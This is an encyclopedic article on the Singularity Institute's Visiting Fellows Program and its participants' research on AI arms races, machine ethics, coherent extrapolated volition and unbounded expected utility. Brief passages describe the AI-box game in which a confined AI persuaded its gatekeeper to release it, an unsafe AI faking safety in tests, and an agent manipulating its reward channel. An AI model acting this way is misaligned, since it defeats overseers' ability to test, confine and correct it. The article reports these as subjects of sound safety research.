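# Participants in the Singularity Institute Visiting Fellows Program and their later careers

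## The fellowship and the evidence of who took part

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that worked on the safety of advanced AI, hosted the Visiting Fellows Program in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2009 to March 2011. Volunteers shared a house for between a week and a few months. They wrote papers, built websites, helped to stage conferences and talked at length about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Some people from that circle later became known for work in AI safety, forecasting or effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to help others. Which of them were fellows in the strict sense is often unclear, because people at SIAI used its titles loosely and much of the evidence is second-hand.

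Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded SIAI in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Their stated purpose was to create a "Friendly" AI, SIAI's term for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people. SIAI moved from the Atlanta area to California in 2005 and held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. In 2007 it widened the purpose stated in its tax filings to include fostering a research community around safe AI. Housing volunteers together was one way to do this. SIAI renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, almost two years after the fellowship closed.

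### From summer interns to year-round fellows

SIAI first took summer interns in 2008. That summer, Google's Summer of Code paid for eleven interns to work on OpenCog, an open-source AI project that SIAI had helped to fund. Timelines has separate entries for the two programs and does not show whether they overlapped, so someone who interned with SIAI in 2008 could have belonged to either.

In February 2009 Michael Vassar became SIAI's president and Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI risk. A post on the site that spring, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, invited readers to spend the summer in the Bay Area. LessWrong had a temporary ban on AI discussion, but the post was exempt because summer was so close. Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. Other strengths, including "dazzling brilliance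 at math or philosophy", were a bonus. SIAI had not yet firmly decided to hold a summer project, and its plans were loose. They included better forecasts of AI progress, academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI might improve itself, and perhaps a curriculum for teaching rationality.

About 15 people gathered for the fellowship in a large house in Santa Clara. SIAI had said it was looking mostly for older people with real successes behind them. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the organisation's finances, instead describes the fellows as graduate and undergraduate students in AI-related disciplines. That description is too narrow, since the group also included a physics student and at least one working software developer.

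In December 2009 SIAI began to advertise places all year round. Anna Salamon, the researcher who handled much of the admissions work, later dated the start of rolling admissions to June 2009, so the summer group probably merged gradually into the year-round programme. On its page of accomplishments for 2009, which Timelines quotes, SIAI called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many fellows had first found the organisation there.

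Applicants sent one email with a résumé and a few sentences on why they were applying. SIAI covered room, board and, for those who needed it, airfare, but paid no stipend. A stay could last from a week to three months, though some people remained much longer. Fellows had few fixed duties. Kaj Sotala wrote in *Travel diary, days 38-47* (2010) that he and others had found the lack of structure hard to adapt to, though he had come to prefer it. By then the fellows' house had started a points system that gave them a rough guide to which projects were worth most but left them free to choose their own.

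The group's base shifted towards Berkeley in late 2010. The fellowship ended in its existing form at the end of March 2011, and SIAI planned to follow it with a "Rationality Bootcamp" from the first week of June to mid-August.

### The cost, and GiveWell's doubts

Almost everything known about the programme's budget comes from one conversation. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellowship, and others from SIAI. Karnofsky reconstructed the conversation from his notes, and Murray and Amy Willey, SIAI's chief operating officer, commented on the draft and corrected it. The result reads like a transcript but is not verbatim. Karnofsky also noted that they had agreed to leave most of the financial figures as rough estimates.

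On those estimates, the fellowship cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. That was a little over a third of SIAI's total spending of around $500,000, and slightly more than Yudkowsky ($80,000), Vassar ($60,000) and Salamon ($36,000) earned between them. The estimates can't be checked against SIAI's tax filings, which combine the fellowship's costs with those of the Summit and other programmes. *SIAI—An Examination* asks SIAI to itemise them.

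The notes contain two incompatible statements about pay, neither of them corrected. The first says that all the fellows, and Murray, receive room and board plus $1,500 a month. The second says that only "Peter, Steve and Jasen" receive the money and the others get just room and board. Peter and Steve are Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, researchers named earlier in the notes. The second version is more likely. Three stipends would take $4,500 of the $15,000 monthly budget and leave $10,500 for rent, food and travel, whereas ten would use up all of it. Karnofsky did not record how many fellows there were that month, so the arithmetic is not conclusive, but SIAI had also told earlier applicants to expect no stipend.

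SIAI staff told Karnofsky that in return they got the company of interesting people for a few months at a time. The fellows of early 2011 were trying to model what would make an AI friendly. They were also thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations, and what it implies for humanity's chances of colonising the stars. Murray added in a comment that fellows were also researching how to raise human intelligence and working to formalise and revise "updateless decision theory", a theory of rational choice that people were discussing at SIAI and on LessWrong.

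SIAI's staff also told Karnofsky that the programme had "almost paid for itself" in donations, but gave no figures. SIAI had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 in the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, which leaves $250,000 to $450,000 from all other sources. If the programme cost $180,000 that year, fellows and people they brought in would have had to give a large part of the remainder. That is possible. Mike Blume, a fellow whom Sotala interviewed in 2010, was looking for a software job to pay for the food and housing of two or three others. But some donors who passed through the house might well have given anyway, and the claim is best read as the organisers' impression.

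Karnofsky agreed with SIAI that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one, if it came first, would do enormous good, but he had doubts about the team. He saw little that he would call "impressive", meaning something many people had tried to do and few had managed, such as patents, commercially viable inventions and publications. He thought that SIAI's existing papers, which were in philosophy, were of questionable relevance.

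SIAI's staff answered that they were already pushing to publish in academic journals and to win more prestigious affiliations. They blamed the thin record partly on changes of direction, such as Yudkowsky's decision to drop a programming language, Flare, after concluding that it solved the wrong problem. They were wary of patents and products because general knowledge of how to build advanced AI might help somebody build an unsafe one first. Karnofsky thought they could prove themselves in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. The staff disagreed but allowed that they might change their minds. Neither side accepted the argument that a tiny chance of success is enough when the stakes are astronomical. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and in May 2012 he explained publicly why GiveWell did not plan to recommend SIAI.

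His criticism applies to the fellowship, although he did not single it out. Most of the research papers that SIAI listed for 2009 went to conferences on computing and philosophy, so they were open to the objection he had just made. But he was asking for proof of an exceptional research team, and building one was only part of the programme's purpose. Blume told Sotala that one of its main goals was, and should be, to seed a community of capable people who would keep working on the problem. Nobody could have judged in February 2011 whether it had met that goal, because the oldest fellowships were less than two years old.

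### Interns, Visiting Fellows and Research Fellows

"SIAI fellow" on its own could mean either a Research Fellow or a Visiting Fellow. Research Fellows belonged to SIAI's longer-term research staff. Yudkowsky and Salamon held that title in 2009, and both were on salary by the time of Karnofsky's interview. Visiting Fellows were volunteers who came for a limited stay and usually received room and board.

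The term "intern" is harder to interpret. Willey began as an intern in September 2009, uncovered an embezzlement that November and joined the staff in December, according to Timelines. Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director from November 2011, started as an intern in April 2011, after the fellowship had closed. Their internships are no evidence that either was a Visiting Fellow. But people in the Santa Clara house used the terms almost interchangeably. One participant used "intern" for a stay in the summer of 2009 and "volunteer" for a return visit that winter, and in 2010 Blume still referred to "full-time interns". An intern in summer 2009 may therefore have been a Visiting Fellow, but a 2008 internship was not a fellowship, because the program did not yet exist.

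### The evidence for each person

The table lists the title each source gives a person, or "no title" if the source mentions the person's work or presence without one.

| Name | Year | Label in the source | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Blume | 2009–2010 | Visiting Fellow | Sotala, quoting SIAI's page on its 2009 fellows |
| Kaj Sotala | 2010 | Visiting Fellow | Sotala, his own account |
| Thomas Colthurst | 2010 | Visiting Fellow | *sing faq*, his own account |
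| Peter de Blanc | 2009 | Visiting Fellow | *SIAI—An Examination*, copying SIAI's list of papers |
| Peter de Blanc | 2011 | Research Fellow | Karnofsky |
| Carl Shulman | 2009, 2011 | No title; author, then researcher | *SIAI—An Examination*; Karnofsky |
| Steve Rayhawk | 2009, 2011 | No title; author, then researcher with a stipend | *SIAI—An Examination*; Karnofsky |
| Nick Tarleton | 2009 | No title; author | *SIAI—An Examination* |
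| Henrik Jonsson | 2009 | No title; author | *SIAI—An Examination* |
| Steven Kaas | 2009 | No title; worked on a paper with Blume | Sotala |
| Andrew Hay | 2009 | No title; worked on a paper with Blume | Sotala |
| Louie Helm | 2010 | No title; took over computer administration | Sotala |
| Justin Shovelain | 2009 | No title; first name only | Sotala |
| Roko Mijic | – | – | Reported, but undocumented |

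The evidence is firmest for Blume, because SIAI itself listed him on a page of biographies of its 2009 fellows. Sotala opened his interview with Blume by quoting the entry, which described him as a doctoral student in particle physics at Santa Barbara. Blume confirmed it, except that he had since abandoned the doctorate. He had come for the summer and was still there the following spring. Sotala had himself been a Visiting Fellow since early April 2010. Colthurst's *sing faq*, a page of questions and answers about his month as a visiting fellow, is undated, but he describes hearing the magician James Randi at the Singularity Summit, which places his stay around August 2010.

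For several others, the evidence is a list of papers and talks from SIAI's 2009 accomplishments page, which *SIAI—An Examination* reproduces under a heading about "SIAI fellows". Being on the list proves only that someone worked with SIAI in 2009, because it also includes talks by Yudkowsky, Salamon and Ben Goertzel (then SIAI's director of research) and a paper co-written by Michael Anissimov, the media director. The list labels only De Blanc a "Visiting Fellow".

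Tarleton and Jonsson each wrote a paper with Shulman that appears on the list. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of his holiday at the 2009 summer programme, where he worked on papers with Shulman and Tarleton. This description fits Jonsson well, and the collaboration makes it likely that Tarleton also took part in that summer's work. Both men were probably 2009 fellows, though no published source calls either of them one.

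Blume remembered helping Kaas and Hay with an economics paper over the summer of 2009, and thought Kaas a far more productive writer than himself. Helm was taking over the house's computer systems from Blume in 2010. Blume also mentioned a "Justin" who was one of the few people in the house with a driving licence. This was probably Justin Shovelain, who sat in on Karnofsky's interview in 2011. All four were close to the programme and may well have been fellows, but SIAI staff and friends also lived or worked alongside fellows.

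De Blanc's change of title looks like a promotion. Karnofsky called him a "research fellow" in February 2011, and Murray, who corrected the same passage's description of de Blanc's current work, did not correct the title. However, de Blanc was not on the list of full-time employees, and his pay was modest. He received $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, which was half of Salamon's salary, plus room and board.

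Rayhawk's position was similar, though he had no title. He was travelling with Salamon before the summer of 2009, when they passed through Santa Barbara and met Blume. Two years later he was living on the same terms as de Blanc, and both men had moved from a survey of research on general AI to preparing demos for a conference on the subject. Because he was attached for so long to a programme of short visits, "resident researcher" describes him better than "Visiting Fellow".

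Shulman's connection with SIAI goes back further still. In August 2005 he was the gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk him into releasing it. Shulman let the AI out. He wrote or co-wrote three of the papers on the 2009 list, and in February 2011 he was working with Salamon to get SIAI's ideas into academic publications. Karnofsky did not name him among the full-time employees or the people with a stipend. Shulman did the kind of work Research Fellows did and was part of the summer of 2009, but nothing here shows that he was ever a Visiting Fellow.

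People have since counted Roko Mijic, a LessWrong contributor, among the fellows. His name is not on the 2009 list of papers, and neither Sotala's interview with Blume nor Karnofsky's notes mention him. He may have been one of the 15 or so people in Santa Clara, or he may have come later, but so far the only evidence that he took part is that people have said so.

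## Carl Shulman's work on AI strategy, philanthropy and forecasting

Carl Shulman was part of SIAI's circle four years before the fellowship began. In August 2005 he was the gatekeeper in an AI-box game and let Yudkowsky's AI out. According to Timelines, it was the third such game Yudkowsky had played. The rules required at least two hours of typed conversation, and the gatekeeper could win just by saying no. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded Shulman.

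Shulman also contributed to Yudkowsky's blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, about whether AI could improve so suddenly that one project would leave the rest of the world behind. His guest post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", applied the question to software copies of human brains. MIRI (2013) thanked him for the post when it published the debate as an ebook. The fellowship therefore cannot have introduced him to SIAI or to the subject he became known for, though he may have found co-authors there.

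Shulman held the title of Visiting Fellow. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) lists him, Steven Kaas and Tom McCabe under that title on its first page. This is much stronger evidence than SIAI's 2009 list of papers, which gives Shulman no title. The current copy carries MIRI's name, so MIRI must have reset it in 2013 or later, but it had little reason to change anyone's old title.

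### Why states might race to build AI

The programme deserves little credit for Shulman's 2009 paper on arms races, because he presented it at a conference in Spain on 2–4 July, when the fellowship's first summer had barely started.

Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) began from a dispute over regulating AI research. Some writers wanted governments to slow the research because they feared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design successively better AI systems too fast for people to deliberate or supervise. Others replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation efforts. Shulman examined how far that comparison holds.

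He returned to the question with Stuart Armstrong, who later worked with him on a mathematical model of the race. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) did not expect AI weapons such as drones to upset the balance of power, since a state that lagged slightly could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried more about a jump in the speed of research. If one state had sole access to advanced AI for a few months and used it to start an intelligence explosion, rivals only months behind might find themselves several generations of technology behind. That gap could let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, which a lead of one generation probably would not.

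Leads of that length have happened before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. A state that took AI seriously would have a strong reason to race if it wanted such power for itself or didn't trust its rivals with it. The argument is weakest on how long the leader could keep its lead, which Shulman and Armstrong recognised depends on whether the leader's own progress outpaces the spread of its ideas to everyone else.

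They thought an AI race would also be more dangerous than the nuclear one, because the catastrophe could come during development. An accident would threaten everybody, while the benefits would go mainly to the winner, so each state would have reason to take more risk than is good for the world. Extra computing power, for instance, lets AI systems run faster or in more copies, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to check in detail what the systems are doing. The states most optimistic about the risk would tend to pull ahead.

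History offers little evidence about whether leaders would hold back from building a decisive weapon that carried a serious chance of ending the world. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations made this look extremely unlikely, so nobody had to decide whether to give up the weapon to avoid that risk.

States therefore have more to gain from an agreement on AI than they had from nuclear treaties, but Shulman and Armstrong expected it to be harder to reach. AI brings large economic and humanitarian benefits long before it becomes dangerous, so a ban would need strong evidence of near-term risk. Nuclear inspectors can look for radioactive materials and specialised equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which would require extremely intrusive monitoring. Sanctions might also come too late to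 hurt a state whose secret project had already succeeded.

They hoped states would agree to develop AI more slowly, with stricter safety measures, and share the benefits. Early AI systems might also help if they gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, because those powers could then enforce safety rules. This solution is uncomfortable because it relies on someone winning the first stage of the race.

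Monitoring looks more feasible now than it did in 2011, because companies train the most capable models in huge data centres that are hard to hide. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites Shulman's 2009 paper for the related point that better government surveillance makes it harder for private developers to work in secret.

### Machine ethics for more capable machines

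The other 2009 paper, *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton), is more likely to have come out of the fellowship. It takes up three pages in the proceedings of a Tokyo conference held on 1–2 October, after the summer in which Jonsson probably stayed with SIAI.

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents behave acceptably. Shulman and colleagues observed that most of the field had planned for the next generation of robots and had therefore relied on some convenient assumptions. The field assumed that these robots would have more autonomy than existing machines but less than a person, that engineers would develop them step by step, and that they would operate within human society. Under those conditions, a designer does not have to get everything right. If a delivery robot keeps blocking wheelchair ramps, people will complain and the manufacturer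 can change the next model.

The usual assumptions may not hold for a machine with human-level abilities or better. It might improve too quickly for anyone to correct it in stages, or become powerful enough that complaints no longer matter. Shulman and colleagues accepted that the assumptions suited the near future, but argued that more capable machines could have a large enough impact to justify studying them in advance.

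The 2010 introduction to AI risk gives examples of why making AI safe is hard. An unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was too powerful to stop, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Fixing an AI's values permanently would also be risky, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI could instead learn what people value by watching and questioning them. "Which Consequentialism?", by Shulman and Tarleton, addresses the further problem of which moral theory to give such a machine.

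### A model of the race

The 2011 abstract on arms races described a planned game-theoretic model. The first reader to comment asked whether a race between corporations deserved attention too, and suggested that IBM might destroy humanity. The model eventually published in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) fits companies as well as states, since its competitors are defined only as "teams".

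Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI is worth 0 to every team. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own level of care.

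If two teams have an enmity of 1 and skills drawn at random between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both settle on a care level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. A team that cut its care to 0.49 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, but its victory would be slightly less likely to be safe. The two effects cancel out, since 0.51 × 0.49 is almost exactly 0.5 × 0.5.

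If both teams know both skill levels, the weaker team drops all its precautions, because it has no other hope of winning, and the stronger team can take only as much care as its lead allows. The skill levels are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the lead averages a third and the average risk rises to 67%. A third team would raise it to 75%.

Reducing hostility between the two teams greatly lowers the risk. If each team considers a rival's safe AI half as good as its own, and neither knows how skilled the teams are, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. If they do know, the risk is still about 42%.

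The result about information complicates arms control. An AI treaty needs inspectors, and inspectors who check whether a state is keeping its promises will also learn how advanced its AI work is. In the model, knowing how far rivals have got makes the race more dangerous. But the model doesn't include treaties. Its teams choose their level of care once and cannot make binding promises or punish cheating. The result is therefore a good reason to be careful about publishing who is ahead, but a much weaker reason to oppose inspections. Armstrong and colleagues published the journal version in *AI & Society* in 2016.

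### From SIAI to Oxford and Open Philanthropy

Shulman gave SIAI as his affiliation in 2011, and MIRI thanked him, together with its research fellows and associates, for his recent research in its *September 2012 Newsletter*. By October 2013 he was publishing through the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. He became a research associate at the institute, which closed in April 2024.

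He also became an adviser to Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky, who had found little to impress him at SIAI in 2011, was one of its founders. The dates of Shulman's advisory work are less clear than those of his papers. Its effect on particular grants is also unclear, as is whether he still held the role in late 2026.

In December 2016 Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano launched a "donor lottery". Donors pay into a pot, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all the money goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution, so someone who puts in $5,000 of a $50,000 pot has a one-in-ten chance of directing the whole sum. That donor still directs $5,000 on average, but only the winner has to research where to give, and the larger sum justifies more thorough research. The scheme suits people who trust the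 other donors to choose sensibly, or who at least don't mind where the others would send the money.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered what people would owe AI systems that had interests of their own. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), they pointed out that a digital mind might get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources, because it could run faster, live on less and copy itself. Maximising total wellbeing might then mean giving all resources to such minds and leaving none for humans.

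Bostrom and Shulman compared that outcome with a division in which digital minds get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Judged by total wellbeing, the second is almost as good, and humans could also do very well, since a ten-thousandth of an enormous digital economy might make everybody rich. The compromise is attractive if someone can guarantee the human share. Shulman's work on arms races gives reason to doubt that anyone can, because it may be impossible to hold a power with a decisive advantage to its promises.

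### AI research that speeds itself up

Much of Shulman's work depends on a forecast that AI could accelerate AI research. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that each improvement makes AI systems better at finding the next one, but that later improvements take more effort because the easiest ones come first.

They expected the first pressure to be strong. They thought software was holding AI back more than hardware, so there might be plenty of spare computers to run many fast copies of the right program by the time somebody wrote it. They also saw no reason for progress to stop near the human level, since humans may be the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation. They gave no date, and wrote that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades.

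Shulman developed the argument in long interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in 2024. He treated it largely as a question about returns to research. When AI does most of the research, better software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. If doubling research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. With smaller gains, progress slows unless developers keep adding chips. Shulman thought the history of computing supported the faster course. He also noted that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour in electricity, so skilled labour could in principle become extremely cheap.

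The main objection is that good ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026) also argued against AI improving itself in a sudden take-off, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Hardware is another difficulty, because the spare computers in the 2010 argument have not appeared and AI companies compete for expensive chips. Large numbers of AI systems doing research would need those chips both to run and to carry out their experiments.

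Evidence from 2026 supports the first half of Shulman's argument, that AI can take over much of the research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take staff days. GovAI also pointed out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions.

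That month, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). Shulman had made a similar case at a conference on computing and philosophy in 2009.

The second half, about returns, is less certain. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, which is useful but not an explosion. The gain grows steeply as the human share shrinks, reaching a factor of 20 at 95% automation. GovAI thinks preliminary evidence points to a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. The share of work that AI does cannot confirm this by itself, because it does not measure how much progress each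 extra unit of research produces.

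## The research of Nick Tarleton, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk

Shulman wrote mostly about how soon powerful AI might arrive and who would control it. Nick Tarleton and Peter de Blanc worked on what goals to give it, and Steve Rayhawk helped build a website for forecasting it. Their papers from this period date from 2007 to 2011, with Tarleton's latest from 2010. De Blanc and Rayhawk were still working with SIAI in early 2011. The papers don't mention the men's later careers, but that isn't evidence that any of them left the field.

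### Moral theories in the hands of a machine

Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. Some researchers in machine ethics had suggested building artificial moral agents around a consequentialist theory, though they knew that consequentialists disagree among themselves. In *Which consequentialism?* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton argued that this disagreement was a serious obstacle.

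Consequentialism has many "free variables", or choices the basic theory leaves open. LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, a summary of the paper, gives several examples. Utilitarians who care about pleasure and pain disagree over how much each experience is worth. Those who care about preferences disagree over what a preference is, and whether it must really come true or the person only has to feel that it has. Both groups must also decide how to combine the good of different people, for instance by adding or averaging it.

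The choice between maximizing total and average wellbeing rarely matters in daily life. Curing a sick neighbour, for example, raises both. But suppose an AI could decide whether the world will contain one million people with a wellbeing of 10 each or 100 million people with a wellbeing of 1 each. The larger population has ten times the total wellbeing and a tenth of the average, so the two theories rank the populations in opposite order.

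Shulman and colleagues thought it was a mistake to expect machines with different moral theories to behave alike just because people with different theories mostly do. They took psychological research to suggest that people make moral decisions largely by unconscious intuition and justify them afterwards. Human utilitarians may therefore agree because they share intuitions that none of their theories contains. A machine built to follow the explicit theory would lack any intuition that its designers forgot to specify, so it could do something that the theory requires but that all its human supporters would refuse to do.

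The argument doesn't depend entirely on the psychological claims, which are open to dispute. A powerful machine would also have options that no person has ever had, and moral theories that agree about how to treat neighbours may well disagree about those options.

Shulman and colleagues rejected writing a moral theory into a machine, partly because philosophers are unlikely to agree on one. They were also wary of letting a machine learn values from the bottom up, because it might generalise wrongly. They recommended research drawing on moral psychology, neuroscience and experimental philosophy, but did not yet offer a design. Their warning about learned values is now the most relevant of these points, because developers shape the behaviour of AI models mainly through training.

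### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) explained and defended a possible solution that Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. Designers would build a system to discover what goals people would want it to have if they thought the matter through, so the designers would not choose a moral theory themselves.

LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that would predict what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. This can differ from what people ask for. A patient with a virus may demand antibiotics, which do nothing against viruses, but he wants to get well and would ask for something else if he knew more.

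The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. An AI that acted on the agreement would protect people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

This neatly addresses the problem of free variables, because the AI would work out what people would decide about sums and averages instead of relying on a programmer's guess. But the proposal has free variables of its own, since somebody must decide whose wishes count, how much the imagined people have learned, and how much agreement is enough. Different answers could produce different AIs. People's considered wishes may also contradict each other, or change with the order in which they learn things. Tarleton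 compared the proposal with other ways of making artificial moral agents and described what it still left underspecified.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition and soon revised it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he planned to have an unexpected insight in late June, then added that it had taken two days, though he still thought the text was roughly right. According to the encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition*, he soon called the concept outdated and warned against mistaking it for a practical strategy. According to Arbital, it is an ideal for a superintelligence that its makers are confident they can align perfectly, and they should not try it on their first AI, although it might suit their second.

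The term is still in use. Editors updated LessWrong's entry in April 2026, and the encyclopedia article cites a 2025 paper by Saša Josifović in *AI and Ethics* about legal frameworks and human volition. This is evidence that people are interested in Yudkowsky's proposal, but not that they still use Tarleton's paper.

### An average that does not exist

Even if people agreed on what an AI should value and wrote it down as a utility function, the AI would still need to compare its options. The standard method is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. De Blanc proved that for a large class of agents, expected utility is undefined or infinite.

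For example, an agent might consider an endless list of hypotheses about what an action will do. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the utilities of the results are 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each hypothesis contributes its probability times its utility, which is always 1, so the expected utility is the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit.

A second action might be twice as good under every hypothesis, but its sum, 2 + 2 + 2 + …, is also infinite, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. If the utilities are instead 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 without settling on a final value.

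Smaller probabilities would solve this particular case. If they were 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, with the remaining two-thirds assigned to a hypothesis where nothing of value happens, the contributions would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. This works because the utilities only double each time, and the probabilities can easily shrink faster than that.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, showed that no such repair is available under broader conditions. He considered agents like AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfectly general AI by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step the agent acts and then receives a perception from its environment. De Blanc made these assumptions:

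- The agent gives some probability to every computable environment, meaning every rule by which a computer program could produce perceptions.
- For each of those programs, a computer can calculate a positive number that the environment's probability is sure to equal or exceed.
- The agent's utility depends only on the sequence of perceptions it receives.
- There is no upper limit to utility, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee more than any given amount of it.

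Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit and a program can find arbitrarily bad perceptions, expected utility is always undefined.

The proof relies on how large a number a short program can print. Put all computer programs in a numbered list and let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints before it stops. For any function a computer can calculate, *B*(*n*) exceeds that function's value at infinitely many *n*. De Blanc built an environment around each program that prints one of these huge numbers. The environment runs the program, searches for perceptions with at least that much utility and shows them to the agent.

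A computer can construct these environments, so it can also calculate a lower bound on their probabilities. Their utilities grow like *B*, which no computable function bounds. Infinitely many of the environments therefore have enough utility to outweigh their small probabilities, and each of these contributes at least 1 to the sum. As in the simple case, this means the sum does not converge.

More experience does not help, because De Blanc built the environments to match everything the agent has already seen, so it never has evidence against them. The agent also cannot do anything about them, because its perceptions in them are the same whatever it does. The result is an extreme form of the argument from tiny chances and astronomical stakes that Karnofsky and SIAI's staff both rejected.

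De Blanc began this work before the fellowship. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he proved a version of the result for an agent that chooses a single input to an unknown function. For that agent, a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded. The later paper extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and learn as they go. Both papers give his affiliation as the mathematics department of Temple University.

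### Ways around the theorem

De Blanc thought the simplest reply might be to use a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the sum converges. But if utility can never exceed 100 and the world is already worth 99, no number of additional happy lives can add more than 1. Many people would find that ethically hard to accept, although an agent with unbounded utility may be unable to choose at all.

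A designer could also exclude some computable environments from consideration, at the risk of excluding the real one, or use a utility function that no computer can calculate. De Blanc's counterexample of this second kind was the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions. This would be a strange thing to want, but it has a finite average despite having no upper limit.

The most attractive way to avoid de Blanc's result is to drop the assumption that only perceptions matter. He called this assumption perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper, and compared it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. His proof would not apply without it, although he suspected that a similar proof might work for some other utility functions.

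Researchers are still working on this problem. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI, which originally maximised a reward signal, to a much wider class of goals. They required utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future can make only a small difference to it. Because their agents have a finite number of possible actions and perceptions at each step, every continuous utility function is also bounded, which avoids de Blanc's problem.

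Wyeth and Hutter also gave an example in which limiting utility is not enough. An agent earns a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*. The reward never reaches 1, so every policy has a finite expected utility. But waiting one more step always earns slightly more, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is optimal. De Blanc's solution therefore ensures that an agent can put a value on its options, but not that one of them is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter do not cite him, so their paper is evidence that researchers are still studying his question, but not that his answer influenced them.

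### What happens to a goal when the agent changes its mind about the world

An agent that cares about the world, and not just its perceptions, needs a description of the world in which to state its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc called this description the agent's ontology and asked what should happen when the agent finds a better one.

De Blanc imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. AIXI avoids it because its goal is to maximise numbers in a reward channel, and the channel stays the same whatever the agent believes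 about physics. He found this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent might learn to manipulate the system that provides it.

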